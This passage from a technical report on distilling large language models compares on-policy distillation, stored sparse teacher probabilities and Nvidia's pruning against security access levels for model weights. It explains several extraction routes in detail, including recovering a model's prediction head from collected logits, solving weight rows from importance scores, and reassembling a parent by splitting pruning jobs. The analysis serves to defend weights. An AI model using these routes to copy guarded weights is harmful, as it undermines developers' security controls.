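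Its code is a working example of distillation through a scoring interface. The experiments ran on Tinker, the company's own training service, where the script requests the teacher's log-probabilities for text the student has generated and never handles the teacher's weights.

### One teacher per subject in Xiaomi's MiMo

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to keep gains in one subject from causing losses in another. This often happens when a model trains by RL on many subjects at once. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding, search and safety, then distilled them into one 309B model. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. The signal is the same log p − log q for each generated token, plus a weighted reward for getting the task right.

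The teachers here are no larger than the student, so distillation doesn't make the model cheaper to run. But training the student requires the same kind of access to these teachers as to larger ones.

On the AIME 2025 maths problems, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On a software engineering benchmark, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just short of its teacher's 74.2. Xiaomi overstates the results when it claims that the student can "perfectly master" its teachers' expertise. In web research, the student closed less than a third of the gap with its teacher, and its creative writing score fell by about four points even though its teacher for that subject was an earlier version of itself.

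Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the method with its alternatives in *MOPD*, using a 30B model with teachers for maths, software engineering and following instructions. For each subject, they measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained student and the specialist, then averaged the results.

| Method | What it needs from the teachers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's text | 94% |
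| RL on all subjects together | Nothing | 88% |
| Adding up the teachers' changes to their shared starting weights | Raw weights | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' text | Text | 82% |
| Averaging the teachers' weights | Raw weights | 33% |

This is one experiment by the method's developers, but it is unusually relevant to security because the same teachers were available at several levels of access. The two methods that needed the weights did worse than the one that needed only probabilities. Training on text alone worked well overall, and in following instructions the student slightly outperformed the teacher. In software engineering, however, it closed only 65 per cent of the gap, against 95 per cent for on-policy distillation. One explanation is that software tasks take many steps, so a student that has never trained on its own errors has more chances to go wrong.

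Ma and colleagues also report that stable training depends on teachers with the same origin as the student. Their teachers and student all started from one fine-tuned model. But Alibaba's method worked with teachers much larger than its students, so a common starting point can't be necessary. The student and teacher must still split text into tokens the same way, which is easy to arrange within one company's family of models.

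### Full distributions in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek went further than Xiaomi. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced the stage of RL on mixed tasks entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KLs to the individual teachers:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

DeepSeek calculates each KL over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It argues that the one-number signal takes little compute but gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. It offers no figures to support this, and Xiaomi's success with the one-number signal suggests that the full distribution isn't always necessary. Xiaomi did have to add safeguards, however. Its software discards tokens when the student's probability for them differs too much between its generation and training programs, and Ma and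 colleagues cap the size of the signal. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that losing the alternative tokens may do more damage when a student has many teachers. This is plausible, but settling it would require a controlled comparison at DeepSeek's scale.

Storing 128,000 logits for every token would have been prohibitively expensive, even on disk. DeepSeek's solution relies on the structure of the network. The last layer produces a vector h, the hidden state, and a matrix W, the prediction head, turns it into logits:

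z = W h

In the larger model, h has 7,168 entries. DeepSeek stores h for each token and multiplies it by W to compute the logits when training the student. Storing h takes about 18 times less space than storing the logits, and the result is the same. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in central storage, and the training system loads them as needed.

This arrangement gives the training software internal activations and part of each teacher's weights, which counts as raw weight access. DeepSeek publishes the finished models' weights, so it had little reason to avoid this. The shortcut reduces the resources needed for training, but computing the loss requires only logits.

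A company that guards its weights might still accept the same shortcut, because handing over W and h reveals little more about the weights than unrestricted logits do. All the logit vectors lie in a space of only 7,168 dimensions, so a team that collects somewhat more than 7,168 suitably varied vectors can work out that space, and hence W up to a change of coordinates. W is also a small part of the model, with about 0.9 billion entries, or roughly 0.06 per cent of the parameters.

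### How much the teacher has to return

Other developers in 2026 made different choices about how much of the teacher's output to use, from one number to the full vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes full-vocabulary distillation from twelve specialists into a 250B model. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists does not increase the computation the teachers need. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers, with the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and one extra category for all the remaining probability. It also minimises forward KL on the student's text, which shows that the choice of loss is separate from the choice of which model generates the text. *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a sparse scoring mode that LMSYS added to its training software to avoid sending unnecessary probabilities.

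| Form of the signal | Numbers returned per token | Grade of access |
|---|---|---|
| Generated token only | 1 | Scoring interface |
| Top 32 tokens | 32, plus the tokens' identities | Restricted logit interface |
| DeepSeek's stored hidden states | 7,168, plus one copy of W | Raw weight access |
| Full vocabulary | About 128,000 | Logit interface |

Keeping only the teacher's top K tokens can make reverse KL push the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives its most likely token a probability of p = 0.7, and the team keeps only that token. If the student gives it a probability of q, the truncated reverse KL is q log(q/0.7), which is lowest when q is about 0.26. Ma and colleagues add the term p − q for each token kept, which moves the minimum back to q = 0.7. *Micius-Flash* avoids the problem with its extra category.

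The interface also depends on whether the team keeps the teacher's most likely tokens or the student's. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* uses the teacher's for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL. To use the student's tokens, the team has to send a list of them for every position, and the interface returns the teacher's probability for each. Ma and colleagues use the teacher's tokens with reverse KL, so their interface needs only the text from the team.

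The one-number signal best suits a company that wants to restrict access. It passes through an interface that cannot generate text, and it leaves a record of only the student's attempts and their scores. That record is probably worth less to a thief than a store of the teacher's solutions, particularly once the student has stopped making the same mistakes. But the company still has to protect the text the teacher generated in the first phase.

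The main problem for this method is the noise that RAND suggests adding to log-probabilities at SL4. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.68, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.029, so modest noise could hide the difference. Random noise averages out over enough tokens, but the team needs more text to get the same improvement, especially late in training.

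### A teacher that answers throughout the run

When a student trains on stored text, the teacher can finish its work weeks earlier and then go offline. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to stay online throughout training, because it scores text that the student generates and the student changes after every update. Thinking Machines' run used about 77,000 prompts with four responses each, so the teacher scored about 2,000 responses before each of the 150 updates. The teacher accounted for about half of the total compute.

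Ma and colleagues show that this need not slow training down. They run each teacher as a separate service outside the training program. As soon as the student finishes a response, the program sends it to the right service and keeps generating others. Scoring a finished text is much faster than generating one because the teacher can process all its tokens at once. In Xiaomi's deployments, the teachers added almost no measurable time. This design also suits a security team, since the teachers' weights can stay on their own machines, which other programs can access only through a small set of functions.

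This method works only if the service answers automatically. If a person had to approve each batch of scores and took one working day, Thinking Machines' 150 updates would take 30 weeks. At SL5, RAND requires approval by several people, which would make the method unworkable across the boundary of the isolated network, however few numbers the team requested. The company would have to move the student's training inside that network or change the method. Some researchers score a batch of the student's early responses once and reuse the scores, which removes the need for a live teacher but trains the student on text it may no longer generate. Using stored probabilities for a fixed dataset avoids the problem, but the student then doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

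An interface that fails on certain kinds of requests could do more harm than a slow one. DeepSeek warns that if a cluster interrupts the student's generation and restarts unfinished responses from scratch, short responses are more likely to survive, and the student learns to give short answers. A security monitor that blocked or timed out long requests would create a similar bias. A company that puts such a monitor in front of its teacher should therefore have the monitor visibly stop the run when it blocks a request, so that missing responses don't change what the student learns without anyone noticing.

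## Stored teacher probabilities in Google's Gemma and Gemini models

Google trains many of its smaller models (the students) on probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) computed in advance. Google runs the teacher on the training text once and saves part of its output, and the students later train on that output without the teacher running. Google does this in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other documents.

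### What Google has published

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, releases the Gemma models for anyone to download, while Gemini is Google's commercial family. The laboratory's *Gemma 2* (2024) compares distillation with ordinary training, and its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the exact number of stored values. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes distillation in the commercial models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds little except that pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's.

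| Family | Distilled models | Kept for each token | Reported gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | A sampled subset, size not given | From 60.3 to 67.7 on three benchmarks, in a test with a 2B student |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 256 of about 262,000 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash and smaller | k values, k not given | "Significant", with no figure |
| Gemma 4 | Not stated | Not stated | None |

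To test distillation for Gemma 2, Google DeepMind trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once to predict the actual next token and once to match the probabilities of a 7B teacher. It also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower for better models. Distillation reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200M model, from 19 to 17 for a 400M model and from 17 to 15 for a 1B model. The distilled 400M model therefore predicted text about as well as the 1B model trained without distillation.

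This comparison counts the student's tokens but not the teacher's computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on it. The 7B teacher therefore used about 14 billion operations per token and the 2B student 12 billion, so distillation more than doubled the computation for the run. With the same computation, the ordinary model could have trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether that would have closed the gap, because extra text helps small models less and less. Google DeepMind notes that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1 to 2 per cent. It presents distillation as a way to simulate training on more text than exists.

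The finished Gemma 2 models are weaker evidence. The 2B model averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks, against 44.0 for its predecessor, despite training on fewer tokens. But Google DeepMind had also changed the architecture. The 9B model averaged 70.2, against 74.4 for the 27B model that was apparently its teacher. Nobody published an undistilled 9B model trained on the same text, so how much the teacher contributed to that score is unknown.

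The teacher for Gemma 3 was probably a Gemini model, though Google DeepMind does not name it. All four Gemma 3 sizes were trained by distillation and use Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, and Google DeepMind describes the two families as designed together. It also tested whether a small student learns better from a small teacher, as earlier research had often found. The smaller teacher was better in short training runs, but the larger one was better in long runs. A company that trains its students on trillions of tokens therefore has a reason to use its largest model as the teacher, which is also the model whose weights it most wants to protect.

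Gemma 3's largest model scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier commercial flagship, on competition maths problems (89.0 against 86.5) but lower on short factual questions (10.0 against 24.9). Reinforcement learning also contributed to the maths score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Still, the pattern resembles that of DeepSeek's student models, which were better at working through problems than at recalling facts.

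For Gemini 2.5, Google writes that storing k teacher probabilities per token multiplies storage and training data throughput by k, but that the improvement in its smaller models justifies this. Google also used distillation for the smaller Gemini 1.5 models, so the method is part of how it builds commercial products, though outsiders cannot check the size of the benefit from its reports.

### One pass by the teacher, many runs by the students

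In the June 2024 edition of the *Gemma 2* paper, Google DeepMind explains that it runs the teacher once and stores only a sampled subset of its probabilities because the vocabulary has 256,000 entries. A later edition omits this explanation.

In a company with separate teams, one team could choose the text and split it into tokens. The team that operates the teacher would then run the teacher on that text. At each position, software inside the security boundary would reduce the teacher's distribution to a short list of tokens and values and save the list with the text. The distillation team would train its students on these files without further queries to the teacher.

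Reusing the files saves a lot of computing. By the same rule of thumb, a 27B teacher uses about 54 billion operations to read a token, the same number a 9B student uses to train on it. The teacher therefore accounts for half the computing for the first student and none for the second. The distillation team can change the student's size or learning rate and start again as often as it likes without rerunning the teacher.

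This arrangement also suits a security team, which could approve a single job and a single export. By contrast, waiting a day for human approval before every update would add 30 weeks to Thinking Machines' on-policy run. Before releasing the files, the team can check that they contain only token numbers and values, in the expected quantity. Monitors for distillation need to recognise only one scheduled job, and if they interrupt it, the company can rerun the missing documents before any student model trains on the files.

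Storing the teacher's probabilities makes distillation less flexible. The team has to run a teacher again whenever it adds documents or switches to a better teacher. The student has to use the teacher's tokenizer and process each token after the same preceding text as the teacher did, because the probabilities depend on that text. The student also trains only on the stored documents, so it never trains on mistakes in its own output.

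Google addresses that problem after pre-training. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma 2 on responses that came mostly from a larger teacher, and also trained it to match the teacher's probabilities on text Gemma 2 had generated. For Gemma 3, it combined distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher with RL. Stored probabilities therefore remove the need for a live teacher during pre-training, the longest stage, but a pipeline like Gemma 2's still needs one for a shorter stage at the end.

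A thief could train a new student model on the stored probabilities, just as they could on DeepSeek's stored reasoning traces. The traces would be easier to use, because fine-tuning an open model on a few billion tokens takes relatively little computing power. To benefit fully from probabilities stored for pre-training, the thief would need enough computing power for a run over trillions of tokens.

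### The arithmetic of a sparse store

Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. At two bytes per probability, the full distribution takes about 524,000 bytes for every token of training text, which is impractical at this scale: even with Llama 3's smaller vocabulary, a trillion tokens would need an estimated 128 petabytes. A sparse store keeps k pairs, each consisting of a token's number and its value. A number from a vocabulary of this size takes about 18 bits and a value might take 16, so 256 pairs take

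256 × (18 + 16) / 8 = 1,088 bytes

This takes about 480 times less space than the full distribution and about 480 times more than the text alone, which needs 18 bits per token. Google's "factor of k" is therefore closer to 2k if each value takes about as much space as a token number.

The student doesn't have to rebuild the full distribution to train on this store. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses models, published a convenient form of the loss in August 2026. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, write the forward KL over the stored tokens, S, as

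KL = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ + M log Z

Both sums run over S only. pᵢ is the teacher's probability, zᵢ is the student's logit, M is the total probability of the stored tokens, and Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the student's whole vocabulary. The first term depends only on the teacher, and the second uses only k of the student's logits. The third uses all of them, but only to compute the single number Z, so the software can process the text in chunks and discard each chunk's logits. With this method, the company trained on passages of 32,768 tokens using 128 gigabytes of memory on one GPU. It estimates that the standard method would have needed about 250 gigabytes.

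Sparse storage also reveals less about the teacher's weights than full logits do. Enough full logit vectors from the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would reveal its prediction head, W. With only 256 logits per position, a team would have 256 equations for the 7,168 unknown entries of the hidden state h, so almost any W would fit the data. This protection weakens if the team can submit the same text repeatedly and get logits for different tokens each time. The interface should therefore always return the same selection of tokens for the same text.

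### Why keeping the top tokens makes a student overconfident

The obvious way to choose the k tokens is to keep the most probable ones. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the teacher's probabilities are (0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). If the store keeps only the top two, their total is M = 0.70. Dividing by M so that they add up to 1 gives the student these targets:

| Token | Teacher | Top-2 target |
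|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 |

A student that learns these targets perfectly will assign 71 per cent probability to a token to which the teacher gave 50 per cent, and it will never generate three tokens that together have a 30 per cent probability under the teacher. More data won't help, because every example from this context contains the same error. Even a student that already matched the teacher would get worse. The gradient on its logits should be zero, but with these targets it is (−0.214, −0.086, +0.15, +0.10, +0.05), so gradient descent raises the first two logits and lowers the rest.

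Using the stored probabilities without dividing them by M does not solve the problem. Ryskulov and colleagues do this, and the gradient of their loss with respect to each logit is M qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's probability for token i. The gradient is zero when qᵢ = pᵢ/M for a stored token and qᵢ = 0 for any other, which are the same targets as in the table. Skipping the division only makes positions with a smaller M count for less in training.

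Truncation could push the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token too low with reverse KL, and it pushes it too high with forward KL. Adding one category for all the discarded probability, as in *Micius-Flash*, would correct the top two targets to 0.50 and 0.20, but the student would still not learn how to divide the remaining 0.30 among the discarded tokens.

The damage depends on how much probability lies outside the stored tokens. After "the capital of France is", one token may have nearly all of it, so M is close to 1. At the start of a sentence, hundreds of words might be reasonable. Rare names and technical terms are also likely to fall outside the list, and the student then learns to give them zero probability where the teacher gives them a small one. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that a few tokens can hold most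 of the probability, but that aggressive truncation can still produce a worse student than training on the full distribution.

### Samsung's random sampling

In 2025, researchers at Samsung proposed choosing the stored tokens at random. In the simplest version, software draws N tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position, with repeats allowed, and counts how often each token appears. If token i appears cᵢ times, its target is

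tᵢ = cᵢ / N

On average cᵢ is N pᵢ, so the average target is exactly pᵢ for both rare and common tokens. The target's variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so more draws make the targets less noisy.

Suppose N = 4 and the draws in the five-token example are token 1 twice, token 2 once and token 4 once. The targets are then (0.50, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0). For a student that already matches the teacher, the gradient should be zero, but it is (0, −0.05, +0.15, −0.15, +0.05). These errors are random, so they cancel over many similar contexts, whereas the errors from keeping only the top two tokens accumulate.

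Samsung's team measured the difference as the angle between the gradient from the sparse store and the gradient from the full distribution. At 0 degrees the two point in the same direction, and at 90 degrees following the sparse gradient makes no progress in the right direction. For example, if the student's current probabilities are (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10), the full gradient is (−0.10, 0, +0.05, 0, +0.05) and the top-two gradient is (−0.31, −0.09, +0.20, +0.10, +0.10), which gives an angle of about 22 degrees.

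In Samsung's test, random sampling produced an angle of 4 degrees, while keeping the top 300 tokens produced one of 30 degrees. At 30 degrees, the sideways component of a step is half as long as the step. When the team trained students with 300 million and 3 billion parameters, storing 12 sampled tokens per position was enough to match distillation from the full distribution. If each count takes 6 bits, 12 tokens take 36 bytes. Some of Google's smaller models have far more than 3 billion parameters, so the result might not carry over to them unchanged.

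Gemma 3 also uses sampling, but possibly in a form that keeps some of the bias. Google DeepMind samples 256 logits per token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, sets the rest to zero and rescales the result to add up to 1. It does not specify whether the targets are counts divided by 256 or the teacher's own probabilities for the sampled tokens. With 256 independent draws, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about 2.5 per cent of samples. If the targets are counts, the token's target is at least 1/256 when it appears, and its average over all samples is correct. If its target is still roughly 1 in 10,000, the average is about a fortieth of what it should be. Rescaling barely changes this unless the sample has missed a large share of the probability. The 256 draws would still cover the common tokens well, which may be enough for the benchmarks Google reports.

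Sampling also reduces the access to the teacher that distillation needs. Each draw is a single token, and a few dozen draws at a position approximate the full distribution, so the interface never has to return a probability. RAND's description of SL3 already allows functions that return tokens. A security team could write a function that accepts a document, runs the teacher once and returns the draws for every position. The extra draws take little compute, because the teacher has already computed the distribution. An ordinary chat interface would be impractical, since the distillation team would have to resubmit every document for each of its thousands of positions.

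### Online and offline training compared

Ryskulov and colleagues tested how much time it saves to store the teacher's logits in advance. In the online version, the teacher stayed in memory beside the student and computed its full distribution at every step. In the offline version, the student trained on the teacher's stored top 100 logits for each token. Both versions ran on a single Nvidia H200 GPU with passages of 8,192 tokens from a public set of conversations.

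| | Online, full distribution | Offline, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 25.9 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| Peak memory | About 103 GB | 78 GB |
| Training loss | Reference | Near-identical |

The offline version took about 29 per cent less time per step. That figure excludes the time needed to run the teacher and store its probabilities, so a company that trains only one student, once, would save less. The saving grows when a team reuses the stored files, as Multiverse did for tens of experiments.

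The near-identical loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the profiling runs lasted only 15 steps and the learning rate was still rising for the first 10, so the two students had little time to diverge. The company compared their losses but not their scores on any benchmark. Samsung's result for the top 300 tokens also suggests caution, though the two findings are compatible. The next token in a chat assistant's answer is often easier to predict than the next token on a web page, so 100 tokens may hold nearly all the probability. A bias that is small at each step also takes a long run to show.

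The teacher was also small. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one GPU with its 3.2B student, which made the online version possible. Ryskulov and colleagues expect the savings to grow with the teacher's size. The rule of thumb supports this, since a teacher with 70 billion parameters would need over seven times as many operations per token as training the same student. A frontier model would need many GPUs of its own, so the realistic alternative to storing its probabilities is a separate service like Xiaomi's, with the teacher on its own machines. Multiverse did not test such a service.

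The experiment also shows that the distillation step needs little from the teacher. The student trained on a list of 100 tokens per position, and hidden-state matching, which requires the teacher's activations, added less than two points on each of two benchmarks. Multiverse still needed the teacher's weights, because it had derived the student's starting weights from the 8B model.

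## Students cut from the teacher's own weights in Nvidia's Minitron

Nvidia, the American chip designer, makes many of its smaller models from a larger model's weights, whereas Google's stored probabilities let a team train a student without reading the teacher's weights. Nvidia copies the large model, deletes the parts that contribute least (pruning), and trains the smaller copy by distillation from the original to recover lost performance. This is the best argument a distillation team has for raw weight access, because no interface that returns text or probabilities can supply a student's starting weights.

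### Measuring, cutting and repairing

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) applies Nvidia's Minitron method to Nemotron-4, a model with 15.6 billion parameters, to produce students with 8.3 billion and 4.2 billion parameters.

Nemotron-4 passes a vector for each token through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons then process each token separately. Minitron can shorten the network by deleting whole layers, or narrow it by deleting heads, neurons and channels (the entries of the vector).

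The team first runs the model on 1,024 sample texts and records how strongly each part responds. A neuron's response to a token is X·w, where X is the incoming vector and w is the neuron's row of weights. The team averages the size of the response over each text, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared averages. With two texts, a neuron that averages 3 on one and 4 on the other scores 5. Heads and channels get similar scores from their own outputs. The team scores a layer either by removing it and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, or by measuring how much the layer changes the direction of the vector passing through it.

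The team then removes neurons and channels from the teacher. Each neuron occupies one row in each of its layer's two neuron matrices, so deleting it deletes both rows. The 8B student keeps 4,096 of Nemotron-4's 6,144 channels and 16,384 of its 24,576 neurons per layer, which shrinks each matrix from 151 million entries to 67 million. Several combinations of dimensions give a model of about the right size. The team found 15 candidates for the 8B student and briefly retrained each one, because their ranking kept changing for about the first 300 steps.

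A freshly cut model is nearly useless until it is retrained. In one test, retraining on 1.8 billion tokens reduced its forward KL divergence from the teacher from 6.33 nats to 0.37. A network that started from random weights went from 12.27 to 2.34 over the same amount of training. The team trained the finished students on 94 billion tokens, with the teacher's logits as the only target.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to two models from other companies, Mistral NeMo and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. They could do this only because both companies had published the models' weights. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores 25, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

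| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4, teacher | 15.6B | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 |
| Its larger student | 8.3B | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 |
| Its smaller student | 4.2B | 94 billion | 58.6 | 24.1 |
| Nemotron-3, trained from scratch | 8.5B | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 |
| Mistral NeMo, teacher | 12.2B | Not reported | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| Its student | 8.4B | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 |
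| Llama 3.1, teacher | 8B | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 |
| Its student, narrowed | 4.5B | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 |

The comparison with Nemotron-3 makes the method look better than it is, because Nemotron-3 belongs to an older generation of models. The students' training data may also explain why two of them beat their teachers at maths. Nvidia didn't have Mistral's or Meta's training data, and it found that a teacher gives poorer guidance on unfamiliar text. It therefore fine-tuned each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data, which also requires access to the weights. A company distilling its own model could skip this fine-tuning by using the original data.

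### How much the inherited weights save

Minitron gives the student a better starting point and the teacher's probabilities to learn from, and only the first requires the teacher's weights. Muralidharan and colleagues partly separated the two effects by training 4B models with equal amounts of compute. With ordinary training, a model that started from random weights scored 24.4 on MMLU, and one pruned from the teacher scored 24.6. Using the teacher's probabilities to train the pruned model raised its score to 37.8. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, pruning added 4.6 points and the teacher's probabilities added only 0.2.

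That experiment did not include a randomly initialized model trained with a teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues trained one and found that the pruned model had a significantly better starting point, but they published training curves rather than benchmark scores. The inherited weights clearly reduce the training a student needs, but nobody has shown that they give it abilities it could not get by training longer on the teacher's logits. Google's distilled students, which trained on trillions of tokens, suggest that longer training works.

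Nvidia's 8B student was trained on 40 times fewer tokens than Nemotron-3, but the saving in computation is smaller because the teacher also had to process every token. By the same rule of thumb as for Gemma 2, the teacher adds 31 billion operations per token to the student's 50 billion, which reduces the saving to about 25 times. The largest model still needs its full training run, so Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train the whole family falls by a factor of only 1.8.

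For a frontier company the proportion could be even lower. If the teacher is 20 times larger than the student and both would train on the same number of tokens, training the student from scratch adds about 5 per cent to the cost of the teacher, so pruning can't save more than that. Deep cuts also work less well. When the team cut Nemotron-4 to 8B, retrained it and cut it again to 4B, the result scored 42.5 on MMLU, against 37.8 for a single cut straight to 4B. The economic case for weight access is therefore strongest when the student is close to the teacher in size, and such a student is also the most likely to need the teacher's level of protection.

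Cutting in stages also helps security, because only the first cut requires access to the largest model's weights. The second cut starts from the 8B student, although the team got better results when the 15B model remained the teacher. A distillation team that is allowed to hold the intermediate model could therefore make smaller students from it, with only a logit interface to the largest model.

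### Nvidia's models in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia has kept using the method on newer models, mostly with moderate cuts. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes cutting a 56B model to 47B so that it could handle longer texts on a consumer graphics card. This took about 300 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company finished training a 12B model as an assistant before cutting it to 9B.

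In 2026 Nvidia moved to much larger models that use a mixture of experts, in which the neurons form many small groups and only a few groups process each token. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, cut Nemotron 3 Super from 120.7 billion parameters to 75.3 billion in three rounds. After each round they trained the model to recover lost performance, using 24, 43 and 53 billion tokens in turn, and then trained it further on long texts. The student scores 82.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 83.8 for its parent, and 56.9 against 59.5 on a software engineering benchmark. It serves about twice as much text as its parent on the same hardware. Using three rounds instead of one improved the average score by only 0.57 points.

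Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) gives the clearest account of the resources needed. Nvidia cut a parent model from 120B parameters to 74B, then trained the smaller model on 120 billion tokens, using 128 GPUs for about 64 hours. This training again used only the parent's output probabilities. Before Nvidia trained the model further and stored its weights at lower precision, it averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with the parent's 57.6.

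Another variant stores several students in one file. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes a family of models made from a 12B parent with 110 billion training tokens. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same with a 30B parent and 160 billion tokens. They ranked the parent's components by importance and trained the full model together with smaller versions that use only the highest-ranked components. Software can then extract a 23B or 12B model without further training.

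### Matching the teacher's activations

Pruning needs the weights for the student's starting point. Hidden-state matching needs the teacher's activations throughout training, because the student learns to reproduce them. If the student's activation vectors are shorter, the training software learns a matrix A that stretches them to the teacher's length. In its simplest form, the additional loss for one token is

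L(hidden) = ‖h(teacher) − A h(student)‖²

The developer chooses which layers to compare and adds this loss to the usual KL loss. This may help because it guides the student through the intermediate steps of the computation, much as reasoning traces guide it through the steps before an answer.

Ryskulov and colleagues at Multiverse Computing tested the two losses separately and together on their 3.2B student.

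| Loss | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | About 28 | About 4 |
| Logits only | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| Both | 60.6 | 67.5 |

Training the student only to match activations left it close to guessing on MMLU. One likely reason is that a loss on an intermediate layer trains only that layer and those before it, not the later layers that turn its output into a prediction. Training on logits recovered most of the ability. Combining the two did best, by 0.7 points on MMLU and 1.6 on GSM8K. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the gain there is about 21 more correct answers, and another training run might not reproduce it exactly. Ryskulov and colleagues call the gain consistent, but they tested only one teacher and one student.

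Muralidharan and colleagues found that matching the teacher's activations as well as its logits did not help students that they had only narrowed. After 18.9 billion tokens, a student that matched both scored 58.0 on MMLU, and one that matched only logits scored 58.3. Continuing with logits alone to 94 billion tokens raised the score to 62.8. Matching activations helped when they deleted half the layers, but the best combination lowered the prediction loss only from 2.155 to 2.141, and some combinations raised it. Narrowing the model instead of shortening it lowered the loss to 2.049, a reduction more than seven times as large. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies Minitron to a Polish-language model, also uses logits alone.

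On this evidence, a team that wants a better student should ask for more computing time before it asks for activations. Activations also take up more space when exported. One vector from Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number, about 20 times as much as a cached list of the top 100 logits. Activations reveal more about the teacher too, because the vectors entering and leaving a layer can be used to train a copy of that layer. Apple reportedly uses Gemini's internals for its own distillation, so it may expect more benefit from them than these experiments found. Nobody has published a comparable test with a frontier teacher.

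### A job's access and a person's access

Pruning requires a program to read the parent model's parameters, but it doesn't necessarily require anyone on the distillation team to be able to open or copy the weights file. The company can run pruning as a reviewed job inside the security boundary, much as RAND's SL3 lets certified functions use the weights on behalf of researchers who cannot read them.

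The distillation team would submit a request giving the parent's name, a target size, an approved dataset and training settings. Inside the boundary, the job would score the parent's components, choose the dimensions, write the cut model to protected storage and train it with the parent as teacher. The parent's logits and any activations would pass only between machines inside the boundary, so the team wouldn't need exported teacher outputs or a logit cache. The team would receive the loss during training and the benchmark results, and would get the finished student once the company had approved its release.

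Nvidia's recent work suggests that such a job is technically feasible, although the company publishes its weights and had no security reason to build one. Bolt's compression ran as 16 consecutive four-hour jobs. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes a parent model, the target hardware and limits on speed and memory, then picks the architecture, prunes and distils without manual design.

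The review would have to look for ways to extract the parent's weights through the job's legitimate outputs. If the team could choose which neurons to keep and could skip retraining, it could run one job that keeps half the neurons in every layer and a second that keeps the other half. The two "students" together would contain the whole parent. The job should therefore select the components itself, enforce a minimum amount of retraining and limit how many students anyone can cut from one parent.

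Importance scores are less obviously dangerous. In the simplest version, a neuron's score is the sum of X·w over the sample texts, which gives one linear equation in the 6,144 entries of w. Anyone who had the scores and the incoming vectors for 6,144 suitably varied sets of texts could solve for the whole row of weights. The team would not normally know those vectors, but a job that also returned activations would supply them. It is safer for the job to return only the dimensions of the chosen architecture, without the scores or activations.

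With these restrictions, nobody on the distillation team needs to be among the 20 people allowed to copy the weights under RAND's SL3 benchmark. The people who maintain the job and its machines still need close supervision, because they could change what the job exports.

### The cost in debugging

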